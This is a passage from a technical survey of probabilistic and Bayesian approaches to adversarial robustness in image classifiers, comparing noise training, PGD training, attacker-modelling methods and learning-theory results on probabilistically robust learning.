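The last row shows the effect of training on the wrong perturbations. Adversarial training on pixel changes gained only four points on the 12 corruptions and lost more than five on clean images, although it helped more on the held-out corruptions. Training on random draws from the learned prior did almost as well as adversarial training on the learned set in every column except the one where an attacker searches that set. That column favours both methods because the attacker is confined to the set they trained on.

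Training on samples from the learned prior also worked better than training on the real corrupted images, which is surprising because the generator learned from those images. In the lighting experiment, real images worked better. The task was to label the materials in photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions. Training on the real photographs gave 45.2% accuracy under changed lighting, compared with 41.5% for samples from the learned prior and 37.2% for a single fixed lighting angle. A learned prior is also only as representative as the pairs it learned from, so if a third of them show fog, the generator will learn that fog is common.

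### Does training need the right noise?

Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, think that an accurate model of real perturbations is usually unattainable and that training doesn't need one. Their objective, the statistically robust risk, is the average loss over a prior distribution of perturbations. They advise choosing a prior that gives some probability to every perturbation that matters, and report that training usually works well when the training noise has a higher variance than the noise present when the network is used.

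Wang and colleagues are motivated by cases where perturbations arise by chance rather than from an attacker, such as a network that diagnoses disease from scans made on imperfect machines in different hospitals. One network might withstand every perturbation on 80% of scans but often be fooled by random noise on the other 20%. They would prefer a network that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall, even if far fewer scans are safe from a deliberate attack.

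They trained CIFAR-10 networks on uniform noise at two strengths and compared them with PGD training. Here are the test accuracies, in per cent, averaged over five runs and converted to the usual pixel scale:

| Training | Clean | Noise up to 8/255 | Noise up to about 25/255 | PGD attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9 | 89.4 | 57.6 | 0.0 |
| Noise up to 8/255 | 92.2 | 92.4 | 76.0 | 0.2 |
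| Noise up to about 25/255 | 87.9 | 88.1 | 89.9 | 3.0 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 86.1 | 40.1 |

When the training noise matches the test noise, noise training beats PGD training by about four points and takes roughly a sixth of the computing time. But accuracy drops by 4.3 points if the training noise is three times too strong, and by 13.9 if it is three times too weak, which supports the advice to err on the high side. PGD training at 8/255 hardly depends on the guess, since its accuracy falls by only two points under the stronger noise.

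Oddly, the network trained on strong noise is also more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones. The likely explanation is high-dimensional geometry. The larger box contains the smaller one, but a uniform draw from it lands in the smaller one with a probability of about 10^(−1545), so in practice the network was never trained on clean or lightly altered images. Its 88.1% accuracy under weak noise must therefore come from generalisation, even though the prior formally includes weak noise.

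The shape of the noise seems to matter less. On MNIST, Wang and colleagues trained a network on noise from a Cauchy distribution, which has heavy tails and infinite variance, and the network still did reasonably well under uniform noise. In another MNIST experiment, they weighted mistakes on the digit 8 a hundred times as heavily as other mistakes. The network trained on Gaussian noise had a lower loss on noisy test images than the ordinary network had on clean ones.

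### Swapping the noise

*PRBench* tests this more systematically. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, each with uniform, Gaussian or Laplace noise at 8/255, and then tested each network on all three. The table gives probabilistic robustness, in per cent, at their largest test scale. That scale is 0.12 for pixel values from 0 to 1, nearly four times the training scale.

| Training | Uniform test noise | Gaussian test noise | Laplace test noise |
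|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.07 | 30.60 | 29.79 |
| Uniform noise | 70.48 | 49.32 | 48.09 |
| Gaussian noise | 85.32 | 70.46 | 69.42 |
| Laplace noise | 84.40 | 66.42 | 65.16 |
| PGD | 94.85 | 91.54 | 91.29 |

Training on the same type of noise used in testing brings no visible benefit. The network trained on Gaussian noise does better under uniform noise than the one trained on uniform noise, and better under Laplace noise than the one trained on Laplace noise. The five networks rank in the same order in every column.

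One reason is that different types of noise can have different variances at the same scale. Uniform noise between −γ and γ has a standard deviation of 0.58γ. The paper gives no standard deviation for Gaussian or Laplace noise, but it says that the training noise stays within the stated radius. If values beyond that radius are moved back to its edge, Gaussian noise that starts with a standard deviation of γ ends up at 0.72γ, and Laplace noise with scale γ ends up at 0.73γ. Gaussian noise at a scale of 0.08 should then have about the same standard deviation as uniform noise at 0.10.

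In these results, the shape of the test noise makes almost no difference once the variances match. The ordinary network scores 61.88% under Gaussian noise at 0.08 and 61.65% under uniform noise at 0.10. The two figures are 82.46% and 82.32% for the uniform-trained network, 92.23% and 92.14% for the Gaussian-trained one, and 96.68% and 96.59% for the PGD-trained one. This is expected when every pixel value gets its own independent noise. The total movement towards a gently curved boundary is then a weighted sum of thousands of small random terms, and such sums are close to Gaussian whatever the distribution of each term. The argument does not extend to fog or rotation, which change many pixels together.

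It also means that the Gaussian- and Laplace-trained networks were probably trained with stronger noise, by about a quarter if the same limits applied, so at least part of their lead over the uniform-trained network may come from the noise's strength rather than its shape.

PGD training's lead at 0.12 is too large for this to explain, but these scores don't account for the PGD-trained network's lower clean accuracy. After multiplying by clean accuracy, as before, the Gaussian-trained network leads by 92.6% to 83.4% under Gaussian noise at the training scale. The two are nearly level at 0.10, and the PGD-trained network leads by 76.7% to 65.8% at 0.12. So PGD training mainly helps against noise much stronger than the defender planned for.

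PGD training does not reliably protect against noise that differs from the training perturbations. On MNIST, with training at 0.3 and Gaussian test noise at 0.45, the PGD-trained network scores 90.42%, while the Laplace-trained one scores 99.52%.

### What ρ means if the prior is doubtful

These experiments suggest that a rough prior is often good enough for training. Interpreting ρ requires a more accurate prior, because ρ is a probability only under μ. The uniform-trained network in *PRBench* fails on 0.9% of uniform perturbations at its training scale, averaged over images. It fails on 9.1% at a scale of 0.08 and 29.5% at 0.12. Each figure is accurate for its own prior, but a defender who doesn't know which scale applies could misjudge the failure rate by a factor of about thirty.

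A guarantee under the prior μ formally carries over to the real distribution of perturbations if the two are close enough. If the density ratio of the real distribution to μ is at most K everywhere, then an image that fails on at most a fraction ρ of perturbations under μ fails on at most a fraction K × ρ of real ones. But K is enormous in high dimensions. Suppose the prior and the real noise are both Gaussian, but the real noise is 10% stronger. For a CIFAR-10 image, the logarithm of the density ratio at a typical real perturbation is about 30, so the ratio is about ten trillion and the bound is useless. Real networks degrade far more gently than the bound allows, but this is an empirical fact about the networks that ρ does not measure.

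Field data can't easily settle the matter either, because PRL applies its tolerance to each image separately. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails on less than 1% of the real perturbations of one image, a tester needs to run it on 299 independent perturbations of that image without a failure. A deployed camera rarely captures the same scene that many times. The average failure rate over all images is much easier to check, since one perturbation per image is enough.

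A more modest approach is to report how much noise a model can take and let the user judge whether that is enough. Giraudon and colleagues measure the largest noise scale at which the probability of a wrong answer stays within a chosen tolerance. They call this measure "distribution-specific" because the tester must name the type of noise. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) proposes a measure that estimates an upper limit on a network's mean squared error for a given perturbation of its inputs. It takes little computation and treats the network as a black box, so a user could repeat it at several noise levels. An engineer who has measured a camera's noise can compare it directly with such results, without first deciding what counts as one perturbation in a hundred.

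## Can the prior describe an attacker who reacts to the model?

Camera noise stays the same when the network that reads the images is retrained, but a spammer whose messages are blocked will rewrite them. To model the spammer's attacks, a defender needs a distribution, μ(δ | θ), that changes with the model's parameters θ. Several research groups build one with Bayesian statistics, which represents anything unknown by a probability distribution. The groups differ mainly in how much they assume about the attacker's aims.

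### Simulating the attacker's decision

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) criticize most earlier work on attacks for treating the two sides as players in a game who know each other's goals and beliefs, which game theorists call common knowledge. This assumption is hard to defend in security, where attackers hide what they want and what they know. Adversarial training makes a similarly strong assumption, that the attacker wants exactly the high loss the defender fears and knows every weight in the network.

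Their alternative, adversarial risk analysis, still assumes that attackers choose whatever serves them best, but leaves the defender unsure what that is. The defender puts a probability distribution over the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, then simulates:

1. Draw one possible attacker from that distribution.
2. Work out this attacker's best action against the current model.
3. Repeat many times and record how often each action comes up.

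The recorded frequencies estimate the attack distribution:

μ(δ | θ) = probability that δ is the best choice for a randomly drawn attacker facing model θ

The defender then picks the model with the best average result over these attacks.

Spam shows why the dependence on θ matters. In an experiment by Rios Insua and colleagues, adding a single word common in legitimate mail raised the share of spam that passed a standard filter from 19% to 50%. In a simpler case with invented numbers, the extra word raises a message's chance of getting through from 10% to 60%. A spammer will add it if the cost is less than half the value of a delivered message. The defender doesn't know that cost and considers every fraction of the message's value equally likely, so half of the simulated spammers add the word and 35% of spam gets through. If the defender retrains the filter so that altered messages pass only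 30% of the time, the spammer gains less from adding the word. Only a fifth of the simulated spammers still do it, and 14% of spam gets through. A fixed prior that kept half of the spammers adding the word would have predicted 20%.

Simulated attackers of an image classifier might differ in whether they want any wrong label or a particular one, whether they know the weights, and how far they can alter the image. If the defender is certain that the attacker knows everything and wants the highest loss in Δ, every simulated attacker submits the worst perturbation, so the average loss over attackers is the worst-case loss.

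If the attacker can't see the model, the defender must also guess what the attacker believes about it, then what the attacker thinks the defender believes, and so on. Rios Insua and colleagues stop at the level where the defender has no more information, and put a vague distribution there.

So the defender still has to choose a prior, but over attackers instead of perturbations. That is probably an improvement, since people have better-founded opinions about spammers' budgets than about directions in a space of 3,072 pixel values. But an attack method the defender has not thought of still gets zero probability. For a neural network, each simulated attacker also needs its own search, so the approach does not avoid the step that takes most of the computation in adversarial training.

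### A likelihood that includes the attack

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, build the attack distribution into the statistical model that the network learns. They call μ(δ | θ) a channel, because the clean image passes through it and comes out altered. In their training method, the label depends on the altered image, which nobody observes. The probability of the true label is therefore an average over the channel:

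expected value of p(y | x + δ) for δ drawn from μ(δ | θ)

Under cross-entropy, p(y | x + δ) = exp(−ℓ(δ)), so the loss for one example is

−log( expected value of exp(−ℓ(δ)) )

For a fixed attack distribution, this is exactly the tilted loss, the soft maximum from the DRO section, with t = −1. At a negative t, however, the formula is a soft minimum. For the toy input it gives

−log( 0.99 × e^(−0.1) + 0.01 × e^(−10) ) = 0.11

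which is below the average loss of 0.199. However high the loss in the bad region, that region can never add more than −log 0.99, or about 0.01. The gradient gives each perturbation a weight proportional to the probability of the true label there, so a perturbation in the bad region gets about one twenty-thousandth of the weight of a harmless one.

The worst-case form of the tilted loss also turns around:

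loss at t = −1 = min over Q of [ expected value of ℓ(δ) under Q + KL(Q‖μ) ]

This describes someone who accepts a penalty for moving the perturbations away from the prior in order to help the model. The Bayesian formula is reasonable for maximizing the model's average probability for the true label. In the toy example that average is already 89.6%, and repairing the bad region could add less than one percentage point. But a defender who chose Bayesian averaging to be more cautious than noise training would get a less cautious method.

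Arce and colleagues don't minimise this loss in their main method. The logarithm of an average is awkward to estimate from a few draws, so they move the logarithm inside the average. By Jensen's inequality, the resulting loss is never lower than the original, so it is a safe substitute. It is also the plain average of ℓ(δ), so their training differs from noise augmentation in its channel, which can contain attacks on the current model. They also train Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution over θ instead of a single value.

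### Adversarial training as a limit

Arce and colleagues prove that standard adversarial training is a special case of this framework with both kinds of uncertainty removed. They first put all of the channel's probability on the worst perturbation. The average over perturbations is then just the loss at that one, so it no longer matters whether the logarithm is inside or outside the average. They then replace the distribution over θ with its most probable value, starting from a flat prior, which gives the usual adversarial training objective.

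The proof shows what adversarial training leaves out, but it doesn't derive the worst-case attacker from any beliefs, because the defender puts that attacker into the channel by hand. The setup is also circular, because the label comes after the attack in the statistical model, yet the worst perturbation depends on the true label, which the attacker wants the model to miss. If there are two classes and an attacker can push the probability of either true label down to 0.1, the formula gives both labels that probability, and they add up to 0.2 instead of 1. The objective still works for training, but it is no longer the likelihood of a proper Bayesian model. One channel in the experiments, a neural network that generates attacks, also takes the true label as an input.

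Arce and colleagues find a related fault in *Bayesian Adversarial Learning*, a 2018 method by Ye and Zhu that alternates between sampling a model and sampling an attack. The model's distribution contains the factor exp(−loss), which favors low loss, and the attack's contains exp(+loss). A joint distribution consistent with both would need a factor of exp(2 × loss) in the part that depends only on the data, but the loss also depends on the model. So no such joint distribution exists, and the sampler isn't drawing from a valid posterior.

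The main experiments use MNIST, with attacks of up to 2 in Euclidean length. The "mixture" channel adds only Gaussian noise 40% of the time, and otherwise uses one of three single-step attacks plus noise. These are accuracies in per cent:

| Training | Clean | One-step attack | 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96 | 32 | 6 |
| One-step attacks, half clean images | 87 | 44 | 14 |
| The same attacks plus Gaussian noise, half clean | 96 | 81 | 67 |
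| Mixture channel | 97 | 86 | 70 |
| Learned channel, half clean | 96 | 81 | 60 |
| Learned channel only | 59 | 54 | 47 |

The second row is the paper's version of adversarial training, which uses single-step attacks. Adding noise to those attacks raises accuracy under PGD from 14% to 67%. The baseline is weak, though, because the test uses 50 steps. On a housing dataset, the same kind of baseline does worse under PGD than a model with no defence, with an error of 1.69 against 0.43. The experiments support adding noise to single-step attacks, but they don't compare this with multi-step adversarial training.

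A second defence in the paper does not change training. Given an altered image, it averages the predictions for training images an attacker might have started from, weighting each by how likely the channel is to turn that training image into the image received. One version had 81% accuracy under PGD and 89% on clean images. It took about 2.5 seconds per MNIST image, compared with 1.6 milliseconds for ordinary prediction.

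### Weighting attacks by their loss

Ding, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *How to beat a Bayesian adversary*, do without beliefs about the attacker's goals. They start from a uniform prior over a ball of radius ε and weight each perturbation by its loss:

μ(δ | θ) is proportional to exp(γ × ℓ(δ)) inside the ball and is zero outside

When the model changes, the losses change, and the distribution moves with them. In Bayesian terms, exp(γ × ℓ(δ)) plays the role of the likelihood, although Ding and colleagues acknowledge that it matches no ordinary model of noise. The number γ is an inverse temperature, a term from physics. At γ = 0 every perturbation has the same weight. As γ grows, the probability gathers at the highest peaks of the loss, and in the limit the attacker always picks a global maximum. (The paper says in one place that γ = 0 recovers the worst case, but its own argument requires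 γ to go to infinity.)

The same weighted distribution appeared earlier as the best response of an attacker who is penalised for departing from the prior. The tilted loss subtracts that penalty from the expected loss under this distribution, while Ding and colleagues minimise the expected loss alone. For the toy input with a bad region of one in a million, their objective is 0.29 at γ = 1 and 9.98 at γ = 2, while the tilted loss is 0.12 and 3.1.

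Leaving out the payment has an odd consequence. Because the distribution depends on θ, the gradient has two parts:

gradient = average of ∇ℓ(δ) + γ × covariance of ℓ(δ) and ∇ℓ(δ)

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. Together, the two parts give each perturbation an extra weight of 1 + γ × (its loss − the average loss), which is negative wherever the loss is more than 1/γ below average. Training then pushes up the loss at these easy perturbations, because a higher loss draws the attacker towards them. In the original toy example at γ = 1, raising the harmless perturbations' loss from 0.1 to 1 lowers the objective from 9.95 to 9.89, even though the model has become worse. The tilted loss never falls when a model gets worse in this way.

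Their algorithm, Abram, keeps a set of "particles", each a candidate perturbation that starts at a random point in the ball. Before every model update, each particle takes several steps up the gradient of the loss, with Gaussian noise added at each step and a projection that keeps it inside the ball. This is a Langevin method, related to Rice and colleagues' sampler but simpler. The model update then uses the average and covariance over the particles. Each particle starts the next round where it ended the last, so the particles can follow the model as it changes. Ding and colleagues prove that an idealised version with infinitely many particles converges exponentially fast, but the proof assumes conditions that imply a single best θ. A deep network has many equally good ones, since swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes θ but not the predictions.

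They trained a small network on MNIST with ε = 0.2 and γ = 1, and tested it with attacks of size 0.1. The mini-batch version uses one particle per image instead of 128. The comparison is with single-step adversarial training (FGSM), and the figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Training | Clean | PGD | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abram | 92.41 | 78.24 | 8.76 |
| Mini-batch Abram | 99.28 | 95.86 | 5.14 |
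| FGSM | 99.44 | 98.85 | 62.60 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that Abram matches FGSM under some weaker attacks but usually can't beat it. Two of those weaker attacks come from their own Bayesian sampler and hardly lower any model's accuracy, so a tie on them is weak evidence that Abram defends as well as FGSM.

The settings may explain part of the result. The noise in each particle step has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.2), or 0.63 per pixel value, which is three times the radius of the ball. In the mini-batch version it is ten times the radius. Unless the gradients are very large, the projection mostly returns random points on the edge of the ball, and the loss has little effect on where the particles go.

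### Probabilistic Adversarial Training

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, use loss weighting with a Gaussian prior. Their method, PAT, combines two distributions. The distance distribution favours images close to the original, and the victim distribution favours images that the model handles badly:

distance distribution: proportional to exp(−c₁ × ‖δ‖²)

victim distribution: proportional to exp(c₂ × ℓ(δ))

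Their product, rescaled to a total probability of 1, is the attack distribution. Adversarial examples lie where the two overlap, so the idea is to train the model to increase the KL divergence between them.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir justify this with a lower bound on probabilistic robustness under the distance distribution. The argument is short. A wrong answer has a cross-entropy loss of at least 0.693, so the average loss is at least 0.693 times the probability of a wrong answer. Rearranging gives

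PR(x) ≥ 1 − (average loss under the distance distribution) / 0.693

For the toy input, the right side is 0.71 and the true value is 0.99. Once the average loss exceeds 0.693, the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing.

The paper writes the average loss in terms of a KL divergence and the victim distribution's normalising constant Z:

KL(distance‖victim) − log Z = a constant − c₂ × average loss

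Pushing the distributions apart in this sense therefore just means lowering the average loss on noisy images, which is what noise augmentation does. The divergence contains + log Z, which cancels the log Z term that the paper interprets as a regulariser, so nothing remains to limit the model's vulnerability across all possible images in the way the paper describes.

The method draws samples from the attack distribution, so it has to correct for their extra harmfulness. It gives each sample an importance weight proportional to exp(−c₂ × ℓ(δ)), which exactly cancels the loss weighting. With the paper's c₂ of 0.42, about 39% of samples for the original toy input would land in the bad region, and the weights would reduce that region's share back to 1%. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir prove that the weighted gradient converges to the plain noise-average gradient as the number of samples per image grows.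 A perfect implementation would therefore be a form of noise training that needs more computation.

The practical version instead draws one perturbation per image and compares weights across a batch of 256 different images. With c₂ in the weights, the hardest images would have almost no influence, so the paper replaces it there with β = 0.001. Losses of 0 and 10 then get weights that differ by only 1%, which leaves almost no correction, and PAT trains mainly on loss-weighted samples. An appendix works out that, with exact sampling, the method follows the gradient of a tilted loss with t = c₂ − β = 0.419, on data that very slightly favour easy images. For the toy input, that loss is 1.26.

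The sampling is far from exact, however. With the paper's c₁ of 0.3, the Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1.29 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, so true samples would barely resemble the original image. The algorithm avoids this because it adds very little noise. A Langevin sampler with its step size of 0.3 should add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.77 at every step, but the published value is 0.001. What remains is almost a pure gradient search for the perturbation with the highest value of

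0.42 × ℓ(δ) − 0.3 × ‖δ‖²

Sinha and colleagues use essentially the same attacker, which is penalized for each unit of squared distance, here by 0.71. This also explains why PAT resists attacks found by search much better than noise training does.

The main tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes. These are CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18, in per cent, with probabilistic robustness (PR) estimated from 100 noisy copies of each image. CLP is an adversarial method that penalises differences between the network's raw outputs for pairs of images, and AT-PR is an earlier method that searches for wide regions of high loss:

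| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | PR, noise scale 0.1 | PR, noise scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.75 | 0.00 | 49.82 | 16.36 |
| PGD | 82.00 | 45.80 | 95.26 | 77.03 |
| CLP | 83.23 | 44.11 | 95.37 | 78.77 |
| MART | 78.56 | 51.30 | 94.26 | 78.29 |
| AT-PR | 80.33 | 40.58 | 95.25 | 78.22 |
| PAT without weights | 82.96 | 32.15 | 94.86 | 79.81 |
| PAT | 82.44 | 32.53 | 95.53 | 80.62 |

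At a noise scale of 0.2, PAT's probabilistic robustness is 3.6 points higher than PGD training's, but its accuracy under a PGD attack is 13.3 points lower. This is very strong noise, more than six times the 8/255 used to train the PGD model. At 0.1, PAT's lead shrinks to 0.3 points. PAT has the highest probabilistic robustness of the main methods in every test across two datasets, two architectures and four noise scales. Its largest lead over PGD training is on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, where it scores 59.78% against 46.90%.

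Many of the PR values exceed clean accuracy, so they need the same clean-accuracy correction as the *PRBench* scores. After this correction, PAT still beats PGD training at 0.2, by 66.5% to 63.2%, but CLP beats PAT at 0.1, by 79.4% to 78.8%. The comparison also lacks a noise-trained network, which matters because the method's ideal form is noise training.

The paper credits the importance weights with much of the gain, because removing them lowers PR at 0.2 from 67.12% to 63.98% on CIFAR-100 with the larger network. Weights that differ by about 1% seem unlikely to have that large an effect. With a ResNet-18 on the same dataset, removing them makes almost no difference (59.83% without, 59.78% with), and adding them to PGD training on CIFAR-10 lowers PR by a point. The tables give one figure per setting with no measure of spread, so chance variation between training runs is a plausible explanation.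 PAT is also slow. Each attack takes 100 steps, and one pass through the CIFAR-10 training images takes about seven minutes on a current graphics card.

### The least favourable prior

The attack distributions above all change with the model. A defender might instead try training on a fixed distribution, the worst one possible. Statisticians call this the least favourable prior, meaning the distribution whose best model has the highest average loss.

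Write R(θ, μ) for the average loss of model θ when attacks come from μ, where μ may treat each labelled image differently. Whoever moves second has the advantage, so

min over θ of max over μ of R(θ, μ) ≥ max over μ of min over θ of R(θ, μ)

On the left, the attacker sees the model first. On the right, the attacker commits to a distribution and the defender then trains on it. A minimax theorem gives conditions under which the two sides are equal. Suppose both equal V, and let θ* be the model with the lowest worst-case loss and μ* the least favourable prior. Then R(θ*, μ*) is at most V, because no attack on θ* causes a loss above V, and at least V, because no model has an average loss below V under μ*. So θ* has the lowest possible average loss under μ*, which means that worst-case training and average-case (Bayes) training against μ* have the same solution.

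For ordinary classifiers, the two sides can differ. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) give an example on a line in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*. Half of the data sit at 0 and are labeled "minus". A quarter sit at −1 and a quarter at 1, all labeled "plus". The attacker can move any point by up to 1. The defender has two classifiers, A and B. A labels a point "plus" only if it is left of −1/2, and B only if it is right of 1/2.

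Against either one, the attacker succeeds every time. The plus points move to 0, where both classifiers answer "minus", and the minus points move to whichever side the classifier calls "plus". Now let the defender toss a coin between A and B for each input. The attacker has to send the minus points left or right without knowing how the coin landed, and fools the classifier only half of the time. The error rate falls from 100% to 75%. (Always answering "minus" would give 50%, so the example depends on having only these two classifiers.)

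The attacker must also choose at random. If it always moved the minus points right, the defender could switch to A and cut the error rate to 50%. The least favourable prior therefore moves them left or right with equal probability. Against that prior, A alone has an error rate of 75%, the best possible, and so does B. But an attacker who sees that the defender has settled on A can raise its error rate to 100%. Training an ordinary network on the least favourable prior can thus produce a model that is optimal for that prior but defenceless against an attacker who reacts to it.

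Randomising helps because it makes the defender's options convex. Under every attack, choosing between two classifiers by coin toss gives an expected loss equal to the average of their losses, which averaging two networks' weights doesn't guarantee. Meunier and colleagues prove that with randomised classifiers the two sides of the minimax inequality are always equal, provided that the loss is non-negative, bounded and upper semicontinuous, which roughly means that it never drops suddenly when the attacker's input reaches a limit point. The 0-1 loss qualifies for ordinary networks if a tie counts as an error, but cross-entropy must be capped. Under these conditions a least favourable distribution always exists, but the best random mixture may exist only as a limit that the defender can approach. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) uses this equality to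 prove that an equilibrium exists in a slightly different version of the game.

One of the algorithms from Meunier and colleagues for finding the equilibrium replaces the worst attack on each image with a tilted loss over random draws. Their bound on the resulting error is small only if t is large compared with log(1/p), where p is the prior probability of a nearly optimal attack. For the earlier example of an attack that needs every pixel change in the correct half of its range, bringing this bound below 0.1 on the 0-1 loss would require t above 40,000. But the bound on the sampling error grows like exp(t). Both are upper bounds, so the method may do better, but they give no useful guarantee for images.

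For CIFAR-10, Meunier and colleagues used PGD instead, and trained mixtures of up to four ResNet-18 networks against attacks on the whole mixture. Accuracy under attack rose by a little over one percentage point compared with a single adversarially trained network, with no loss of clean accuracy. Training took about four times as long with two networks as with one, and about twelve times as long with four.

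## Is learning easier once the maximum is dropped?

Robey and colleagues support probabilistically robust learning (PRL) with two theorems. The first shows that, in high dimensions, a model allowed to fail on a fraction ρ of perturbations loses almost no accuracy on clean data. The second shows that allowing these failures can reduce the number of training examples a learner needs. The first result holds mostly because the goal is much weaker than worst-case robustness, and later work has considerably narrowed the second.

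### The cost of robustness with Gaussian data

The first theorem concerns two classes of points in d dimensions. Each class is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the two are centred at a vector w and at −w. The perturbation set Δ is a ball whose radius ε is smaller than the length |w|, and the prior is uniform over the ball. Robey and colleagues look for the linear classifier with the lowest PRL error.

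A linear classifier has a flat boundary, so a perturbation's effect depends only on how far it moves the input towards that boundary. Suppose a correctly labelled input lies at distance r from the boundary. The worst attack succeeds if r is less than ε. The random perturbations that succeed form a spherical cap, the part of the ball of radius ε around the input that lies beyond the boundary. The input fails under PRL only if this cap takes up more than a fraction ρ of the ball's volume. Let v be the value of r at which the cap takes up exactly that fraction. The input then fails if r is less than v, so for a linear classifier, PRL at radius ε is the same as worst-case training at the smaller radius v.

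The best linear rule predicts the class centred at w if

(1 − v/|w|) × (x · w) > q/2

where q is the logarithm of the other class's frequency divided by this one's. At ρ = 1/2, v is zero and this is the best rule for unperturbed data. At ρ = 0, v equals ε and it is the best worst-case rule. In this model, at least, PRL interpolates as intended.

In high dimensions, any one component of a uniform draw from the ball is nearly Gaussian with standard deviation ε/√d, so

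v ≈ z × ε/√d

where z is the level that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability ρ. For ρ = 0.01, z is 2.33. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, √d is 55.4, so v is about 4% of ε. A linear rule that handles 99% of perturbations need only withstand worst-case attacks about 4% as large. A much stricter tolerance changes little: at one perturbation in a million, v is still only 9% of ε. Raising it to half of ε would take a ρ of about 10^(−194).

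If the classes are equally common, |w| = 2 and ε = 1, the best rule has an error of 2.3% on unperturbed inputs, 2.5% under PRL at ρ = 0.01, and 15.9% in the worst case. The theorem concerns the gap between the lowest PRL error and the lowest clean error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for any fixed ρ above zero but does not shrink at ρ = 0.

When the classes are equally common, q is zero and all three error rates belong to the same classifier, so they differ only in what counts as a failure. The worst-case rule lowers clean accuracy only when the classes differ in size. If the class at w makes up a tenth of the data, the worst-case rule predicts that class less often, and clean error rises from 1.2% to 1.9%, while under the PRL rule clean error stays at 1.2%.

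Robey and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression, where the difference can be larger. In one example, the 3,072 input values and the label noise all have standard deviation 1, the true weights have length 1, and perturbations have length up to 1. The lowest possible squared loss on clean data is 1. Under worst-case training, the best linear predictor always predicts zero, which gives a loss of 2. With ρ = 0.01, the true weights have a ρ-quantile loss of about 1.07.

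The vanishing gap depends on keeping the Euclidean radius ε fixed as d grows. Most image experiments instead limit the change to each pixel value. If a perturbation is drawn uniformly within that limit, its component along any given direction has a standard deviation of about 0.58 times the limit, regardless of the number of pixels. So v does not shrink as d grows, but it does become small relative to the worst attack, which can grow in proportion to √d.

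### Counting examples

The second theorem is about sample complexity, the number of labelled examples a learner needs to find a classifier that performs nearly as well as the best one in the hypothesis class. The hypothesis class is the set of classifiers available to the learner, such as those given by every setting of the weights in one network architecture.

The standard measure of a class's richness is its VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labeling the inputs plus or minus, it contains a classifier that gives those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Rules of the form "plus if x is above c" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can label the lower of two points plus and the higher one minus. In ordinary learning, a class can be learned from a finite number of examples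 exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

Robust learning depends on which examples count as failures, and the possible patterns of failure can be far richer than the class of classifiers itself. Robey and colleagues use this fact in their construction. For a chosen tolerance ρ₀ below 1/2, they place m points far apart, with m just above log₂(1/ρ₀), and label them all plus. Each classifier has its own m-digit binary code and outputs plus everywhere except in a tiny region near each point where its code has a 1.

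In the worst case, the classifier fails at exactly the points where its code has a 1. Every code occurs, so every pattern of failures does too, and the failure patterns have a VC dimension of at least m. The class itself has a VC dimension of only 1. At any tolerance from ρ₀ to 1 − ρ₀, the tiny regions no longer count. To estimate the lowest achievable error within a margin e, the number of examples needed is of the order of

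log₂(1/ρ₀)/e² in the worst case, and 1/e² under PRL

The construction gives a real but modest separation. It uses 8 points for ρ₀ = 0.01 and 21 for ρ₀ = one in a million. The ratio of sample complexities grows only with the logarithm of 1/ρ₀, although the paper's conclusion describes PRL's sample complexity as "exponentially lower".

PRL also has the advantage here for a rather trivial reason. At the stated tolerances, every classifier in the class has the same loss on every example, so no classifier is better than another, and the examples serve only to estimate their shared error rate. The theorem asserts only that such a class exists, and the class is built after ρ₀ is chosen. Robey acknowledges in his thesis that PRL's sample complexity can rise from that of ordinary learning to that of adversarial learning, even while PRL protects against the overwhelming majority of perturbations.

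### When the tolerance is already used up

Raman and colleagues show that a tolerance does not, in general, help proper learners, which must return a member of the hypothesis class. Training a network of fixed architecture is proper in this sense. An improper learner could return something else, such as a majority vote of several members.

For every ρ from 0 up to but not including 1, there is a class with VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn under PRL's 0-1 loss, however many examples it sees. The proof uses ordinary perturbations, drawn uniformly from a ball.

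The construction again uses coded regions, but adds another region near each point that has a prior probability of exactly ρ and on which every classifier outputs minus. This region uses up the whole tolerance, so any coded region, however small, raises the failure probability above ρ. The failure patterns are therefore as rich as in the worst case.

Raman and colleagues defeat a proper learner by taking 3m such points and keeping only the classifiers that fail at exactly m of them. The data come from 2m of the points, and the learner doesn't know which. One classifier in the class is perfect on these data, because its m failures are all at the other points. But a learner that has seen only m examples has to guess which m points its classifier should fail at. For some choice of the 2m points, its error exceeds 1/8 with a probability of at least 1/7. Joining such classes for every m gives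 one class for which no finite number of examples is enough. An improper learner could handle these data by answering plus everywhere.

The two theorems don't conflict, because all failures fit within the tolerance in Robey and colleagues' class, whereas every classifier in this class is exactly at the tolerance limit. Real networks are unlikely to be exactly at that limit for many images at once, but the quantile objective doesn't reward them for staying well below it.

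### Smoothing the threshold

The difficulty comes from the jump in PRL's 0-1 loss. The loss on a given example depends on p, the probability that a perturbation drawn from the prior fools the classifier. When p equals ρ, the example passes, but an arbitrarily small increase in p makes it fail.

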